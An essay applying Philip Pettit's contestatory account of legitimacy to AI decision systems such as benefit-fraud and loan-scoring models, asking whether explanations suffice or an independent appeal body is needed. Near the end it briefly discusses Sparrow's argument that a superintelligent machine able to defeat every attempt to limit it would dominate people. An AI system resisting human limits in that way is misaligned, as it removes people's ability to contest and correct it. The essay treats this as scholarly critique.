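# Pettit's contestatory account of legitimacy and AI decision systems: is an explanation enough, or must there be a body to appeal to?

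## What is the dispute about explanations and appeals?

Public agencies and private companies use software to score people, and use the scores to decide whether to grant loans, pay benefits, revoke visas or interview candidates. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what these organisations owe a person they decide against. One proposal is an explanation of how the software reached its result, and another is an appeal to somebody who can change that result. Philip Pettit's political philosophy bears on the choice because he argues that the legitimacy of power over people depends partly on their ability to challenge how others use it.

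### A loan refusal and a letter

Suppose a public scheme makes small loans to households in hardship. A woman applies after losing most of her working hours. The scheme's software scores her by comparing her details with the records of past borrowers, and the scheme turns her down because her score is too low. A few days later she gets a letter explaining that her income over recent months was irregular and that she owed money to another lender. Both facts did lower her score, and the scheme has hidden nothing from her.

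A decision can be bad even if the explanation of it is accurate. The applicant may have repaid the other lender in the spring, so that the scheme's records are out of date. Or the records may be right, and she may object that a hardship scheme shouldn't count irregular income against people when it is the reason many of them apply. Either way, she now knows what to object to, and she writes back. But nobody at the scheme has a duty to read her reply or reconsider the decision, and nobody outside it has the authority to consider her objection. If an official happens to read her reply and agrees with her, she may get the loan. Otherwise the refusal stands. She has no assurance that the outcome will depend on whether her objection is good.

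The scoring software is an *AI decision system*, which uses a model (here, a statistical pattern drawn from earlier cases) to score or classify people, and whose output settles, or largely settles, a decision about them. The applicant is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. The scheme is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system to decide. The developer, who built the system, may know best why the score came out as it did, but only the deployer can grant the loan.

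The letter is an *explanation*, that is, information about why a system gave a certain output or how it works in general. A decision subject can use an explanation in two ways. In *recourse*, she accepts the refusal as correct and changes her own circumstances to do better next time, for instance by paying off a debt. In *contestation*, she challenges the refusal itself, with a real chance of changing it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, say that recourse aims at a future decision and contestation at a past one. They add that recourse is cooperative and contestation adversarial, since a deployer may lose trust, or even face liability, if the decision subject finds its mistake.

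Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation by what the person believes. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the lender's forecast that she would not have repaid and wants to become a person who would, whereas someone who contests the decision believes she would have repaid. A letter advising our applicant to find steadier work might help her in a year's time, but it would not help her contest the decision if the scheme has got her debts wrong.

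Contestation also requires someone to hear the challenge. In *internal review*, the deployer reconsiders the decision. An *independent appeal body* is separate from the deployer and may be a court, a tribunal or an ombudsman. A court's ruling binds the deployer, while an ombudsman can often only make recommendations.

### Where such systems are in use

The loan scheme is invented, but Britain has a similar one. New claimants of Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The department provided 1.4 million advances in the financial year 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or a little under £600 on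 average.

According to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, requests that the model rates as high risk go to a member of staff, mixed in with a control group of other requests. That person approves or declines each one without seeing a risk rating or knowing that a model made the referral. DWP presents this as a safeguard against human bias, and it may well be one. But it can also hinder contestation, because the official who declines a claimant's request may be unable to tell her why it came under scrutiny.

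Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected around 7,000 of the requests that the model flagged over three years. A fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but that staff rejected flagged requests from the two groups at equivalent rates. So the extra flags did not reflect a higher rate of confirmed fraud. For people whose flagged requests staff approved, the median delay was one day. The department judged the risk of unfair treatment to be minimal and said that it would retrain the model.

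The DWP model is at the edge of what counts here as an AI decision system, because its score determines who faces a check but an official always makes the final decision about who gets the money. The check is also less than a fraud inquiry. DWP stated in a written answer of October 2026 that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The official's role also matters legally, because the specific British right to contest an automated decision does not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement (Huq, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, 2026). DWP says that claimants can appeal "as standard", but it is unclear from that phrase who hears the appeal, which matters a great deal to the dispute.

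South Africa used automated vetting to decide who was eligible for its Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in 2020. The High Court later found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, and in August 2026 the case was still on its way to the Supreme Court of Appeal, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

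In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk describes a starker example from US immigration. Under the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy of March 2025, an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The students received no evidence or grounds for the decision, whereas the loan applicant at least receives a letter. The same issue arises when private organizations deploy AI, and Freiesleben and colleagues take their examples from lending, hiring and the detection of cheating in exams.

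### The kindly master

In the loan story, the scheme's staff may be decent people who read most of the replies they get and correct most mistakes. Why would that not be enough?

Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton University, is a leading defender of republicanism, an old tradition that understands freedom as having no master. His view bears on the loan case because he holds that a state avoids being its citizens' master only if they share in controlling it, which they do partly by contesting its decisions.

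In an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit retold the standard Roman example of a slave whose gentle and rather gullible master lets him do almost anything he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but the Romans still counted him as unfree because everything he did depended on his master's permission. The word *domination* comes from their word for his condition. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines a person as dominated in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will, whether or not the agent ever uses that power. His modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets it pass at election time, so that the worker speaks only by the employer's permission.

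Republicans traditionally call such power "arbitrary". Pettit uses the word descriptively, to mean something like "unchecked", and he distinguishes an arbitrary power to interfere from a power to interfere in arbitrary, unreasonable ways. The loan scheme might apply sensible criteria evenly and still hold arbitrary power in his sense, if nobody else has any control over how it uses them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who, over the years, comes to understand his master's temper and learns to stay on his good side, so the master interferes with him less. The slave is certainly better off, but republicans deny that he is any freer, because the master can still do to him whatever he could do before. A person who learns from a letter explaining a decision what raises her score, and rearranges her life to suit, seems to be in a similar position.

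The comparison with a slave who learns to read his master's moods is an inference from republican theory, since Pettit has written little about AI. It fits explanations used for recourse much better than explanations used to contest a decision. An applicant who learns that a scheme relied on a debt she had already repaid has grounds for an appeal, provided there is a body to hear it, whereas understanding a master's moods gives a slave no such grounds.

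### Two senses of "institutional"

The dispute is over whether there must be a body to appeal to, and much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the claim that contestation must be institutional. The claim can mean only that some standing arrangement obliges the deployer to respond to challenges. If a loan scheme refuses an applicant, a review desk inside the scheme would meet this weak requirement, provided its staff had a duty to reconsider the refusal and to answer. The strong requirement is that an independent body can overturn the decision. An ombudsman who can only recommend is independent of the deployer but does not meet it, because the deployer may decline the advice.

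Public debate often conflates the two. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) studied 65 submissions to a consultation on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. One of the framework's principles was that people affected by an algorithm should have an efficient process for challenging its use or output, but it did not specify who would run that process. Respondents agreed that contestability is meant to protect individuals, but reached no consensus on what it consists of. Lyons and colleagues also note that guidance on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, interprets the right to contest automated decisions as a right to internal review. Such a right would be institutional only in the weak sense.

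Pettit once offered his own students an arrangement of the strong kind, or something near it. He told Mounk that he was shocked at the power he had over his students when he began teaching in America, and he promised them that if any of them felt unfairly treated, he would have an independent examiner judge the matter. But if the arrangement rested only on his promise, he could have withdrawn it, so the students still partly depended on having a considerate professor. On republican grounds, it would be better for the university to guarantee the examiner, whatever the professor thinks.

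Pettit's published account does not settle the loan case by itself. In *Domination and Subordination* he lists the courts, the media and the streets as places where people can contest what a state does. Courts are institutional in the strong sense, but newspapers and demonstrations are not institutional in either sense, because no government has a duty to answer them, even if they can force it to act. He also thinks that an independent judiciary is probably necessary if the rule of law is to restrain a state, but this does not imply that a judge must be able to review every refusal of a small loan.

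The dispute is about whether the scheme must have a standing duty to answer the applicant's objection, and whether somebody outside the scheme must be able to overrule its decision.

On one view, an accurate explanation is enough, because a person who can show what went wrong can take her case to the deployer, a newspaper or her elected representative. On another, independent appeal is essential, and a tribunal that can call for the file and decide afresh will protect her even if the explanation she received was poor. Lyons and colleagues want both an explanation and a route of challenge, with processes for reviewing the decision, though the review they describe could be internal. Pamuk holds that individual challenge is the wrong level, and that the public needs a *justification* of the whole system that citizens can dispute politically. A justification in this sense defends the system's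 aims and effects by reference to a norm.

The view that an explanation is enough is hard to find in a pure form. Huang and Grote define contestability by what the decision subject is told, but they also assume that a review is available. She must receive information that can support a demand that the deployer withdraw its decision, and the information is good enough when it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that the usual kinds of explanation give sufficient grounds for overturning a decision. But they expect most disputes to end in negotiation between the individual and the decision maker without reaching a court, and they argue that decision makers who remain committed to their own principles should give way when the evidence against a decision is good enough. This may well describe what usually happens, but the individual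 still depends on the decision maker's willingness to give way, as a Roman slave with a good case depended on having a kindly master.

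## What does Pettit require before power counts as legitimate?

A person who depends on a decision maker's willingness to give way is in a weak position, but this does not by itself show that the decision maker's power is illegitimate. Pettit's most compact argument about what legitimacy requires, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019), concerns the state and applies to companies only by extension. A state might claim to be legitimate because of the benefits it delivers, the merit of its rulers, the consent of its citizens or their collective command over it. Pettit finds all four grounds inadequate and concludes that citizens must share equally in controlling what the state does.

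### Legitimacy, justice and authority

Pettit uses "legitimacy" to mean the moral justification of the way a state exercises its monopoly of power over its citizens. He leaves aside whether states should exist at all, because nobody can abolish the system of states, and so nobody could act on the answer. How a particular state uses its power is a practical question, since people can make it behave differently.

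Pettit calls legitimacy a matter of vertical justice, between a state and its citizens, as distinct from horizontal justice, among citizens. A state can be legitimate without establishing a fully just society, or illegitimate even if the society it establishes is broadly just. If a public loan scheme adopted perfectly fair lending criteria, that would serve horizontal justice but would not settle whether the state's relation to its citizens was just.

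Legitimacy also differs from authority, which here means an independent right to coerce, punish and tax. Pettit argues that a state has whatever authority it has because it exercises its power legitimately, whereas some philosophers try to establish a state's authority first and derive its legitimacy from that.

Pettit argues that a state's legitimacy gives citizens a duty to contest its laws within the system and not try to overthrow it. Their duty to obey a law has a different source. It seems to come from the law's fairness or its usefulness in coordinating people, and it would hold to some extent even under an illegitimate state. Foreign residents have it too. From the duty to object within the system, Pettit infers that a more or less legitimate state ought to establish ways for citizens to contest its laws. It would be odd to require people to object only through a state's own channels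 if the state had none. Civil disobedience, in which someone openly breaks a law and accepts the punishment, is available under any system, but he plainly has more than that in mind. Contestation therefore enters his account before any argument about control.

Pettit's theory covers a state's citizens, by which he means its adult, able-minded and more or less permanent residents. Foreign nationals are formally free to leave, so in one sense the state has no monopoly of power over them. The students who lost their visas under "Catch and Revoke" are therefore a borderline case for the theory as he states it, even though a power to cancel someone's visa at will looks like plain domination.

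### Good results and good rulers

A dictator might give a country just laws and an efficient administration. Thinkers in the republican tradition found it absurd to call such a regime legitimate just because it provides these benefits. The dictator's subjects are in the same position as the slave with the gentle master.

Pettit's historical example is the British Parliament's repeal of the Stamp Act in 1766, after the American colonists protested against it. At the same time, Parliament asserted in the Declaratory Act that it had full power to make laws binding the colonists. Pettit says that this assertion particularly enraged them. They had got what they asked for, but they would depend on Parliament's goodwill again the next time they had a grievance.

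Pettit raises the same objection to several proposals from recent political philosophy. He argues that a state isn't legitimate just because it serves people's aims better than they could themselves, chooses its rulers impartially by lottery, makes reliable judgements of fact and value, or could justify its way of governing to reasonable citizens. The last two proposals matter most for AI decision systems, if the theory extends to them, because a deployer who explains a decision usually hopes to show that it was reliable or justifiable. A deployer could show both and still hold unchecked power. Pettit finds it barely conceivable that a state under equally shared control would deliver none of these benefits, but he treats them as results of what makes the state legitimate, not as the ground of its legitimacy.

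Daniel Bell, a political theorist, defends an idealised version of Chinese practice in which officials rise by proving their expertise and virtue. Pettit concedes that a virtuous ruler differs from a merely benevolent one. A benevolent dictator may treat people well because he happens to want a good name in history, and he may stop wanting it. A virtuous dictator would treat them well even when it was difficult or unattractive. But human virtue is not hard-wired, so he could still become corrupt or give way to a moment of weakness, and the citizens would then lose that good treatment. They are safer than under a benevolent dictator, but they still depend on the ruler's will. Pettit allows that this objection would lose its force against rulers who were incapable of losing their virtue, but he calls that supposition fantastical.

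Kant was perhaps the only otherwise liberal philosopher to hold that people must always work within the system, even under a state that dominates them. On Pettit's reading, Kant allowed the subjects of a tyrannical government the "freedom of the pen", which let them try to persuade the ruler to act differently but not call for a change of regime. Applicants to a loan scheme have about as much freedom if they may write back but nobody there has to answer.

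### Consent and collective command

Neither benefits nor merit can make a state legitimate, because both leave it able to interfere in people's lives at will. Pettit concludes that a legitimate state must not impose an independent will on its citizens, and asks how any state could avoid doing so.

Pettit briefly considers a state that has no will of its own, in which a robot rules and does all that citizens might wish. He doubts that even an ideal robot could keep adjusting the law as technology, culture and people's sense of their own interests changed. If it could, people would still need a way to decide how to establish robotic rule and later to question whether to keep it. Otherwise later generations would live under the will of those who had introduced it.

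Making sure that no official dominates anyone does not help much either. A judge may have no real choice about a sentence and may impose it with great reluctance, in which case she is not exercising a will of her own. Pettit treats the state as an agent in its own right, which pursues goals through its officials and can dominate people even if none of those officials does.

Pettit does not base legitimacy on citizens' consent. If every citizen had to endorse every law, each would have a veto, and no real state could work that way. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau required only unanimous agreement to live under an assembly that decides by majority or, for Hobbes and Locke, under rulers whom such an assembly appoints. Pettit thinks this is no more feasible, and adds that consent at the outset does not prevent domination afterwards. In classical Rome, for example, a foreigner might in rare cases agree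 to become a slave in order to live in the city, but he would still be a slave.

Pettit grants that people might also, in principle, consent to a state's power by staying when they could leave. But moving is difficult, and because every state controls its borders, the freedom to leave one country gives a person no right to enter another. Even if all borders were open, every available state might dominate its members.

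Rousseau's other idea was that the people should form a single general will and command the state to carry it out. He thought a majority vote would reveal this will, provided the citizens were well informed, voted on general laws and thought as members of the people. Someone who lost the vote could then conclude that she had been mistaken about what she willed as a member of the people. Pettit sees no reason for her to accept this unless she also accepts a dubious doctrine about people's "true" wills. She would often have good grounds to suspect that faction had decided the vote.

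Pettit also objects that majority voting could give the state inconsistent instructions. Suppose that Ann, Mary and Tom vote on whether p is true, whether q is true, and whether both are. Ann and Mary accept p, Mary and Tom accept q, and only Mary accepts both. The majority has then affirmed p, affirmed q and denied that both are true, although each voter is consistent. The same could happen when citizens vote on laws, since many laws are logically connected.

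### A passport at a week's notice

After rejecting consent and command, Pettit gives the example of a man who spends more than he would like on impulsive weekends abroad. He gives his passport to a friend and tells her to return it only at a week's notice. When he asks for it on an impulse, she refuses, and he has to stay at home. She has interfered with his choice, but she doesn't dominate him, because she uses her power on terms he set.

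Pettit wants the state's power over a citizen to be like the friend's power over the traveller, and he addresses three differences between them. One is that the traveller created the friend's power, whereas no citizen set up the state. Pettit replies that nobody now living imposed the state on anyone. In his view, it is an irreversible legacy of history, and a citizen should be concerned with whether she can constrain how it treats her.

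The friend also has power over only one person, while the state has power over millions, so no citizen can dictate terms to it regardless of the effect on the others. Pettit replies that a citizen has no grounds to complain about having to live among other people. If she demanded special control over the state, she would be trying to dominate them, so citizens must share control equally.

The hardest difference to overcome is that the traveller chose the terms, whereas citizens will never agree unanimously on any. Pettit answers that constraints on the state could serve the same purpose without unanimous agreement, if they came from a system of influence to which everyone has equal access and if everyone prepared to live on equal terms with others were ready to accept them.

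For Pettit, power is legitimate only if citizens who accept equality would accept the constraints on it and the people subject to it have a share in holding it to them. This second requirement, influence, distinguishes this last reply from the view Pettit has already rejected, that a state is legitimate if it could justify itself to reasonable citizens.

### Tough luck and the well-behaved committee

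Any workable system of control leaves officials some discretion, so Pettit proposes what he calls the tough-luck test to tell how much is too much. Suppose a zoning decision lowers the value of your house. If the state does not dominate you, you have no reason to resent the decision as the act of a hostile or indifferent will, and you can regard it as bad luck, like a natural accident. In a seminar handout, *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) adds that people have no reason for resentment if the system of control forces every government decision to register and balance rival claims, including their own.

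The test is whether people have reason for resentment, regardless of whether they feel it. For Pettit, domination is an objective condition that may hold even if no one notices it, so a state cannot pass the test by keeping people content. A tactful refusal letter may leave its reader feeling that she was merely unlucky even if she was not.

For Pettit, one bad decision doesn't make a state illegitimate. He allows for breaches so long as they are incidental, isolated and "ideally remediable". He doesn't say in the chapter who should remedy them, but the last condition would be hard to meet if individuals had no way to get a wrong decision corrected.

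He then describes an imaginary committee that governs a whole state. Its members may argue only from considerations that are relevant from everyone's point of view, such as fairness, efficiency or privacy, whereas members of some committees bargain for whatever suits the people they represent. A member whose only argument for a proposal is that it would benefit her own constituents will lose the others' esteem and may face ridicule. Pettit asks us to assume that the committee follows this rule perfectly when choosing its options and voting method and when making its final decisions.

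Citizens would then have little to complain about in the content of the committee's decisions, because every decision would have a defence in terms they all regard as relevant. They would still have a complaint about its power, because the committee follows good reasons by choice and nothing forces it to. Pettit concludes that it still dominates them.

This example is the part of the chapter most relevant to explanations. The committee acts on reasons it could publish without embarrassment, but in Pettit's view that does not make its power legitimate. Its power would become legitimate if institutions open equally to everyone made it increasingly hard for the committee to act in any other way.

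Pettit's sketch of these institutions begins with regular, competitive elections and safeguards against a moneyed or cultural elite. Separate bodies would handle tasks that elected politicians might be tempted to manipulate, such as drawing electoral districts or publishing economic data, and independent auditors would check those bodies. People could contest decisions at every level, in courts or commissions, in the media or on the streets, under a constitution that is not too easy to amend. Pettit admits that existing democracies have these arrangements only in part and rarely as a coherent package. He offers the theory as a guiding ideal and thinks of legitimacy as a matter of degree.

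### Authors and editors

Equal control by millions of people can't mean that each of them sets the direction. Silva (2015), in *Non-domination and Political Institutions*, explains that in Pettit's book *On the People's Terms* (2012), control requires influence but also something more. An ordinary citizen who starts directing traffic at a busy junction has influence, because some drivers will follow his signals, but many will ignore him and the jam may get worse. He would have control only if he could move the traffic in the direction he intended.

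Someone can have control while doing nothing. A rider has *active* influence over a horse when she pulls the reins. If the horse is already going where she wants, she can leave the reins slack, and her influence is *virtual* as long as she is ready to pull when the horse strays. Pettit adds a looser kind, *reserve* influence, which a rider has when she has no route in mind but could still turn the horse if she came to want one.

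Pettit compares democracy to publishing. Barros (2023), in *O modelo de democracia contestatória de Philip Pettit*, explains that an author has active control over a text by writing it. An editor has virtual control because she sets criteria in advance and can later request changes or reject the text. Pettit thinks citizens should have both roles. Through elections, they collectively and indirectly author public policy. As individuals and groups, they should also have *editorial control* over it, which they exercise by contesting government decisions. Barros observes that contestation may offer less power but more precision, because it can only stop or correct a decision but lets the person affected challenge that particular decision.

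The comparison is imperfect because an editor can reject a manuscript on her own authority, whereas Pettit has dismissed the idea of a state in which each citizen has a veto as unworkable. A single citizen's power must therefore be weaker than an editor's. It is presumably the power to have her objection properly considered, with a real chance that the decision will change.

An example from Pettit's (2024) *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy* shows what virtual control involves. Someone drives home by habit, without thinking about the route. Her judgement stays in control in the background if she would notice a wrong turn and then work out how to correct it. Both conditions are necessary. A passenger might notice the wrong turn as quickly as she does, but he can't correct it unless she listens to him.

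In his chapter *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), Pettit argues that democracy needs both elections and contestation because government can go wrong in two ways. It may overlook policies that would serve the common interest, which he calls false negatives, and it may adopt policies that do not serve it, which he calls false positives. Competition for votes brings neglected proposals forward, while contestation helps to weed out policies that should never have passed. In *Two dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2004), Pettit adds that few of us would call a country a democracy, however impeccable its elections, if it had no provision for contestation, such as a viable opposition or an independent judiciary.

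A person in a permanent minority can cast an equal vote every time and still lose every time. According to Silva, Pettit therefore requires popular influence to be individualised, unconditional and efficacious. Influence is individualised when it is equally open to each citizen, and Pettit thinks only a system of individual contestation alongside elections can provide this. It is unconditional when it does not depend on the willingness of officials or anyone else to permit it, and efficacious when its results pass the tough-luck test. Our loan applicant's influence over the scheme is not unconditional, because an official has to be willing to read her reply.

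In *Democracy, National and International* (2006), Pettit divides contestation into reactive, representative and regulative forms. People may challenge a decision after it is made, representatives may challenge it for them, or standing rules may limit in advance what a government can do. His examples include courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, public opinion, opposition parties, social movements and constitutional limits. Parties fit the scheme a little awkwardly. *Political Parties and Republican Democracy* points out that republican theorists accept parties as necessary but have not fully worked them into their accounts, partly because partisanship seems to threaten the kind of reasoned politics Pettit has in mind.

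In the 2025 handout, Pettit draws the line differently, between hands-on protest, through the media, the courts or the streets, and protest at arm's length, in which bodies such as independent NGOs, inspectorates or citizens' assemblies act on the public's behalf. Either kind can be active or on standby. If citizens are ready to protest against an abuse, and the government knows it, they exert some control even when they aren't protesting.

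### Where the giving of reasons stands

Pettit's best-known list of requirements is in chapter 6 of *Republicanism* (1997), where he says that people can contest government decisions only if they have a basis, a channel and a forum. Barros explains more fully that citizens must have access to the reasons for a decision, and that the decision must come from public deliberation on considerations with common support, so that everyone recognises a basis on which to challenge it. There must also be channels through which citizens can address public officials, and a suitable public forum to receive their challenges and answer them satisfactorily.

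Reasons give a challenger a basis for her argument, but she still needs a channel to deliver it and a forum to judge it. Barros also reports Pettit's view that decisions are not legitimate simply because a government gives reasons for them and the people consent. Explicit consent from everyone is unattainable, and implicit consent counts for nothing because a government could claim it for any decision that nobody resisted by force.

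The 2006 paper names two preconditions of contestation. The first is a set of reasons that people on all sides accept as relevant to public decisions. The second is a system of transparency in which decision-makers put their reasons on record.

Pettit argues that even a divided society can have a common stock of reasons, because disagreement itself produces one. He gives the example of people on a beach who form a human chain to reach a struggling swimmer. Some may want the tallest person at the front, while others may think that strength or experience matters more. They can disagree about who is tallest and how much height should count, but in arguing they accept that height could count. As people try out arguments on each other, the considerations that everyone accepts as relevant build up into a common stock. Bargaining puts this process at risk. If the tall man says he will help only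 if he gets the glory of going first, he is no longer offering the others a reason they could share.

Once there is such a stock, the loan applicant can use the recorded reasons to object either that a reason is false or that it is the wrong kind of reason to use.

Pettit separates reason-giving from control most clearly in the 2025 handout. He says a government is made *controllable* by a constitution, checks and balances, and the rule of law. The rule of law requires, among other things, that those who make, execute or adjudicate the law provide "an explanation, in public terms, of the reasons for their decisions". He then asks which institutions allow citizens to do the controlling, and names contestation and the selection of officials. Explaining decisions therefore helps make a government open to control, but he doesn't list it among the means by which citizens exercise control. Because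 the explanation has to give reasons in public terms, it is also closer to a justification than to a list of the inputs that lowered a score.

Pettit consistently treats giving reasons as necessary, but in these schemes it never replaces contestation. The schemes less clearly require that every decision be open to appeal before an independent tribunal. The 1997 scheme comes closest, since its forum is at least a standing arrangement with a duty to answer challenges satisfactorily. The lists of 2019 and 2025, like the one in *Domination and Subordination*, include courts alongside the media and the streets as venues for contestation. Pettit's remarks on unconditional influence favour a firmer requirement, because a person who has to hope that a newspaper will take an interest in her case depends on the newspaper.

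### Judges, experts and the articulate

Other republicans accept Pettit's ideal of freedom but reject the institutions he derives from it. Silva compares him with two of them, Richard Bellamy and John McCormick, and argues that people will always dispute what "republican democracy" means. If Silva is right, the ideal of non-domination alone does not settle what kind of body, if any, should hear appeals.

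Bellamy's criticism is the most relevant here because he objects to courts and expert bodies as guardians of the public interest. He doubts that anyone could identify common interests apart from political struggle. As Barros reports the argument, experts have their own values and prejudices and may disagree. When they do, they usually decide by majority, so a citizen protected from a majority of voters may instead be subject to a majority of the panel. Bellamy thinks people's protection from domination comes from their political equality. Silva links him with Jeremy Waldron, a liberal critic of judicial review (the power of courts to strike down legislation).

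Pettit's reply, drawn from *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit 2004), is that elected representatives respond to their own or their party's interest in being re-elected. When a decision affects that interest, as the drawing of electoral districts does, they would be judges in their own cause. The 2025 handout extends the point to judges and regulators, who might acquire motives at odds with their jobs if they had to win elections. It proposes instead that impartial, qualified people be appointed, briefed and checked through transparent procedures. Pettit also sees dangers in the rival view, and in *Democracy* (Pettit 2024) he calls the populist notion of a "will of the people" metaphysically obscure and warns that it invites the tyranny of the majority.

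This is a good argument against letting politicians, or people who hope to please voters, decide certain questions. It is a weaker defence of experts, who can be free of electoral motives and still have others. Pettit's later work is stronger on common interests than Bellamy suggests, because it appeals to reasons that people already accept as relevant when they argue, and these need not exist apart from politics. But Pettit concedes that such standards may be quite indeterminate. Somebody has to apply them to each case, and that person will have discretion.

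The force of the majority-rule objection depends on what the challenger wants. Waldron objects to courts that overrule legislatures. If our loan applicant says that she repaid her debt in the spring, a tribunal that finds in her favour applies the scheme's own rules to the correct facts without overruling any policy. But if she argues that the scheme should not count irregular income at all, the tribunal would have to change a policy that may have democratic backing, and Bellamy's question about why a few unelected people should decide this becomes serious.

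Another complaint is that Pettit's citizens can only contest decisions. Nadia Urbinati, whose criticism Barros also summarises, finds in his model an old antidemocratic habit of treating collective decision-making as passionate and lacking in reason. Axtmann (2019), in *Freedom and political form*, traces this habit to the writers Pettit claims as ancestors, including Cicero, Harrington and Madison, many of whom feared the common people and wanted to keep them from governing. He quotes Pettit's slogan, "No democratization without depoliticization", and argues that the theory no longer gives the people a role as an actor that could transform anything. Pettit does keep elections, and holds that they commit everyone to the freedoms on which contestation depends. The complaint has some force, though it matters less to a person who wants one wrong decision undone than to people who want a different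 benefits system.

Pettit requires equal access to the system of control, but people with equal access may differ greatly in their ability to use it. A challenger has to know that a decision can be contested, find the time to contest it, and put her grievance in terms that others will accept as relevant. The rule that keeps committee members from arguing for their own constituents could also count against a claimant who has an excellent case but doesn't know how to state it, and can say only that the refusal has left her without money for rent.

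Pettit's best resource here is protest at arm's length, in which an inspectorate or an NGO speaks for people who cannot easily speak for themselves. This would work better for faults that affect a whole group than for errors in a single case. An inspectorate that examines thousands of files may well discover that a scheme treats one group of applicants worse than another. It is much less likely to discover that one woman repaid a lender in the spring, which she could have reported herself.

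## Does Pettit's standard apply to decisions made with AI, and to companies?

Pettit defines domination as a relation between a person and an agent with the power to interfere in her choices, so applying his theory to a decision made with AI requires identifying that agent. An inspectorate that finds a fault in a scoring system has a similar need, because it must know whom to order to fix it. When a loan scheme uses software to help decide to reject an applicant, the agent could be the model that scored her, the official who relied on the score, the scheme that deployed the model or the company that developed it. If the power lies with a company, Pettit's theory may not apply to it at all, because the theory is about the legitimacy of states.

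### The model, the official, the deployer and the developer

Pettit thinks something can be an agent without being able to dominate anyone. In his 2019 chapter, he counts even a small household robot as an agent if it scans a room and puts the furniture back in order every evening, because it represents its surroundings and acts on them for a purpose. To dominate a person, an agent must also know what a choice is, identify her options and be able to decide, according to its wishes, whether to interfere with them. A model that turns an applicant's bank records into a number has no wishes about her choices, so on this account it can't dominate her, even if much depends on the number.

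Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will, leave officials less discretion and are free of the biases that come from a human judge's mood or hunger. But if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, Sparks and Jayaram require that citizens have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge the decisions and the algorithm does not "simply transmit the will of its creators". If an algorithm has no will of its own, removing the loan officer may just move the power to whoever chose the algorithm.

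Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, is readier to attribute power to machines. He holds that an AI system itself exercises power when its decisions materially affect people in ways that its designers and deployers can't foresee or control. One of his examples is Claude, a language model that Anthropic trained partly by having it rank answers against a list of written principles. The principles overlapped, sometimes conflicted and had no order of priority, so much of the interpretation was left to the model. Lazar adds that this doesn't make the model morally responsible, and that the company also exercises power through it. Power in his sense requires less than domination in Pettit's, so the two views are compatible. Still, a system that converses with an applicant, works out what she wants and chooses how to respond comes closer to meeting Pettit's conditions than a scoring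 model does.

The extreme case is a superintelligent machine, one that far exceeds human abilities in almost every domain. Many researchers who worry about such machines want to ensure that they will be friendly. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's philosophy to argue that friendliness would not be enough, because people would still be under the machine's power, as pets are under a kind owner's. Following Pettit on contestation, Sparrow holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". The powerful must listen to arguments, and something must be able to stop them if people remain unconvinced. A friendly machine might listen very well and do what people wanted, but it would not meet the second condition if it could defeat every attempt to limit it.

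Sparrow doubts that designers could make a machine incapable of wanting to act against humanity's interests, and he is unsure whether a machine with such hardwired motives would count as an agent. It would also be stuck with a fixed idea of people's interests, which might be wrong. He concludes that concern for freedom gives us strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

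A loan scheme's scoring model is very different from this, because the scheme can switch it off at any time. But Sparrow's distinction also applies to the scheme. A deployer that explains each refusal and listens to the reply has met only half of the requirement if nobody can make it change the decision.

The official is less likely to dominate people than it seems, because for Pettit she does so only if she could refrain from interfering without significant loss to herself. A loan officer who would risk her job by departing from the score does not meet that condition, and neither does the reluctant judge in Pettit's example. If she may approve or refuse as she likes, she has power over applicants, and somebody needs to check that power. The DWP staff who decide on advances without seeing a risk rating seem to have some discretion of this kind.

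Pettit holds that a group becomes an agent when its members go along with a procedure for settling its purposes and judgements, and act as the procedure requires. A loan scheme with a lending policy and staff who follow it is such an agent. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit allows that even a team with a limited set of ready-made plans can dominate people. His example is a group of lifeguards, who would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A department that merely runs its software by the manual can therefore dominate people too.

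Pettit also requires a dominator to be aware of its power. A deployer meets this condition even if it doesn't understand its own model, because it knows that it can turn applicants down. The condition matters more for developers. If a flaw in a developer's product shuts out everyone from one district without the developer knowing, the flaw does harm, but it is hard to call it domination by the developer.

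Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, nonetheless argues that developers dominate the users of AI systems in core sectors such as healthcare in three ways. Developers make decisions that affect users and the wider society. The systems' technical limits, such as their opacity, leave gaps in accountability. Underlying social structures also strengthen developers and weaken other people's ability to contest developers' decisions. Maas concludes that making a system more explainable can't solve the problem by itself, because a solution must address the social, legal and economic arrangements around the system.

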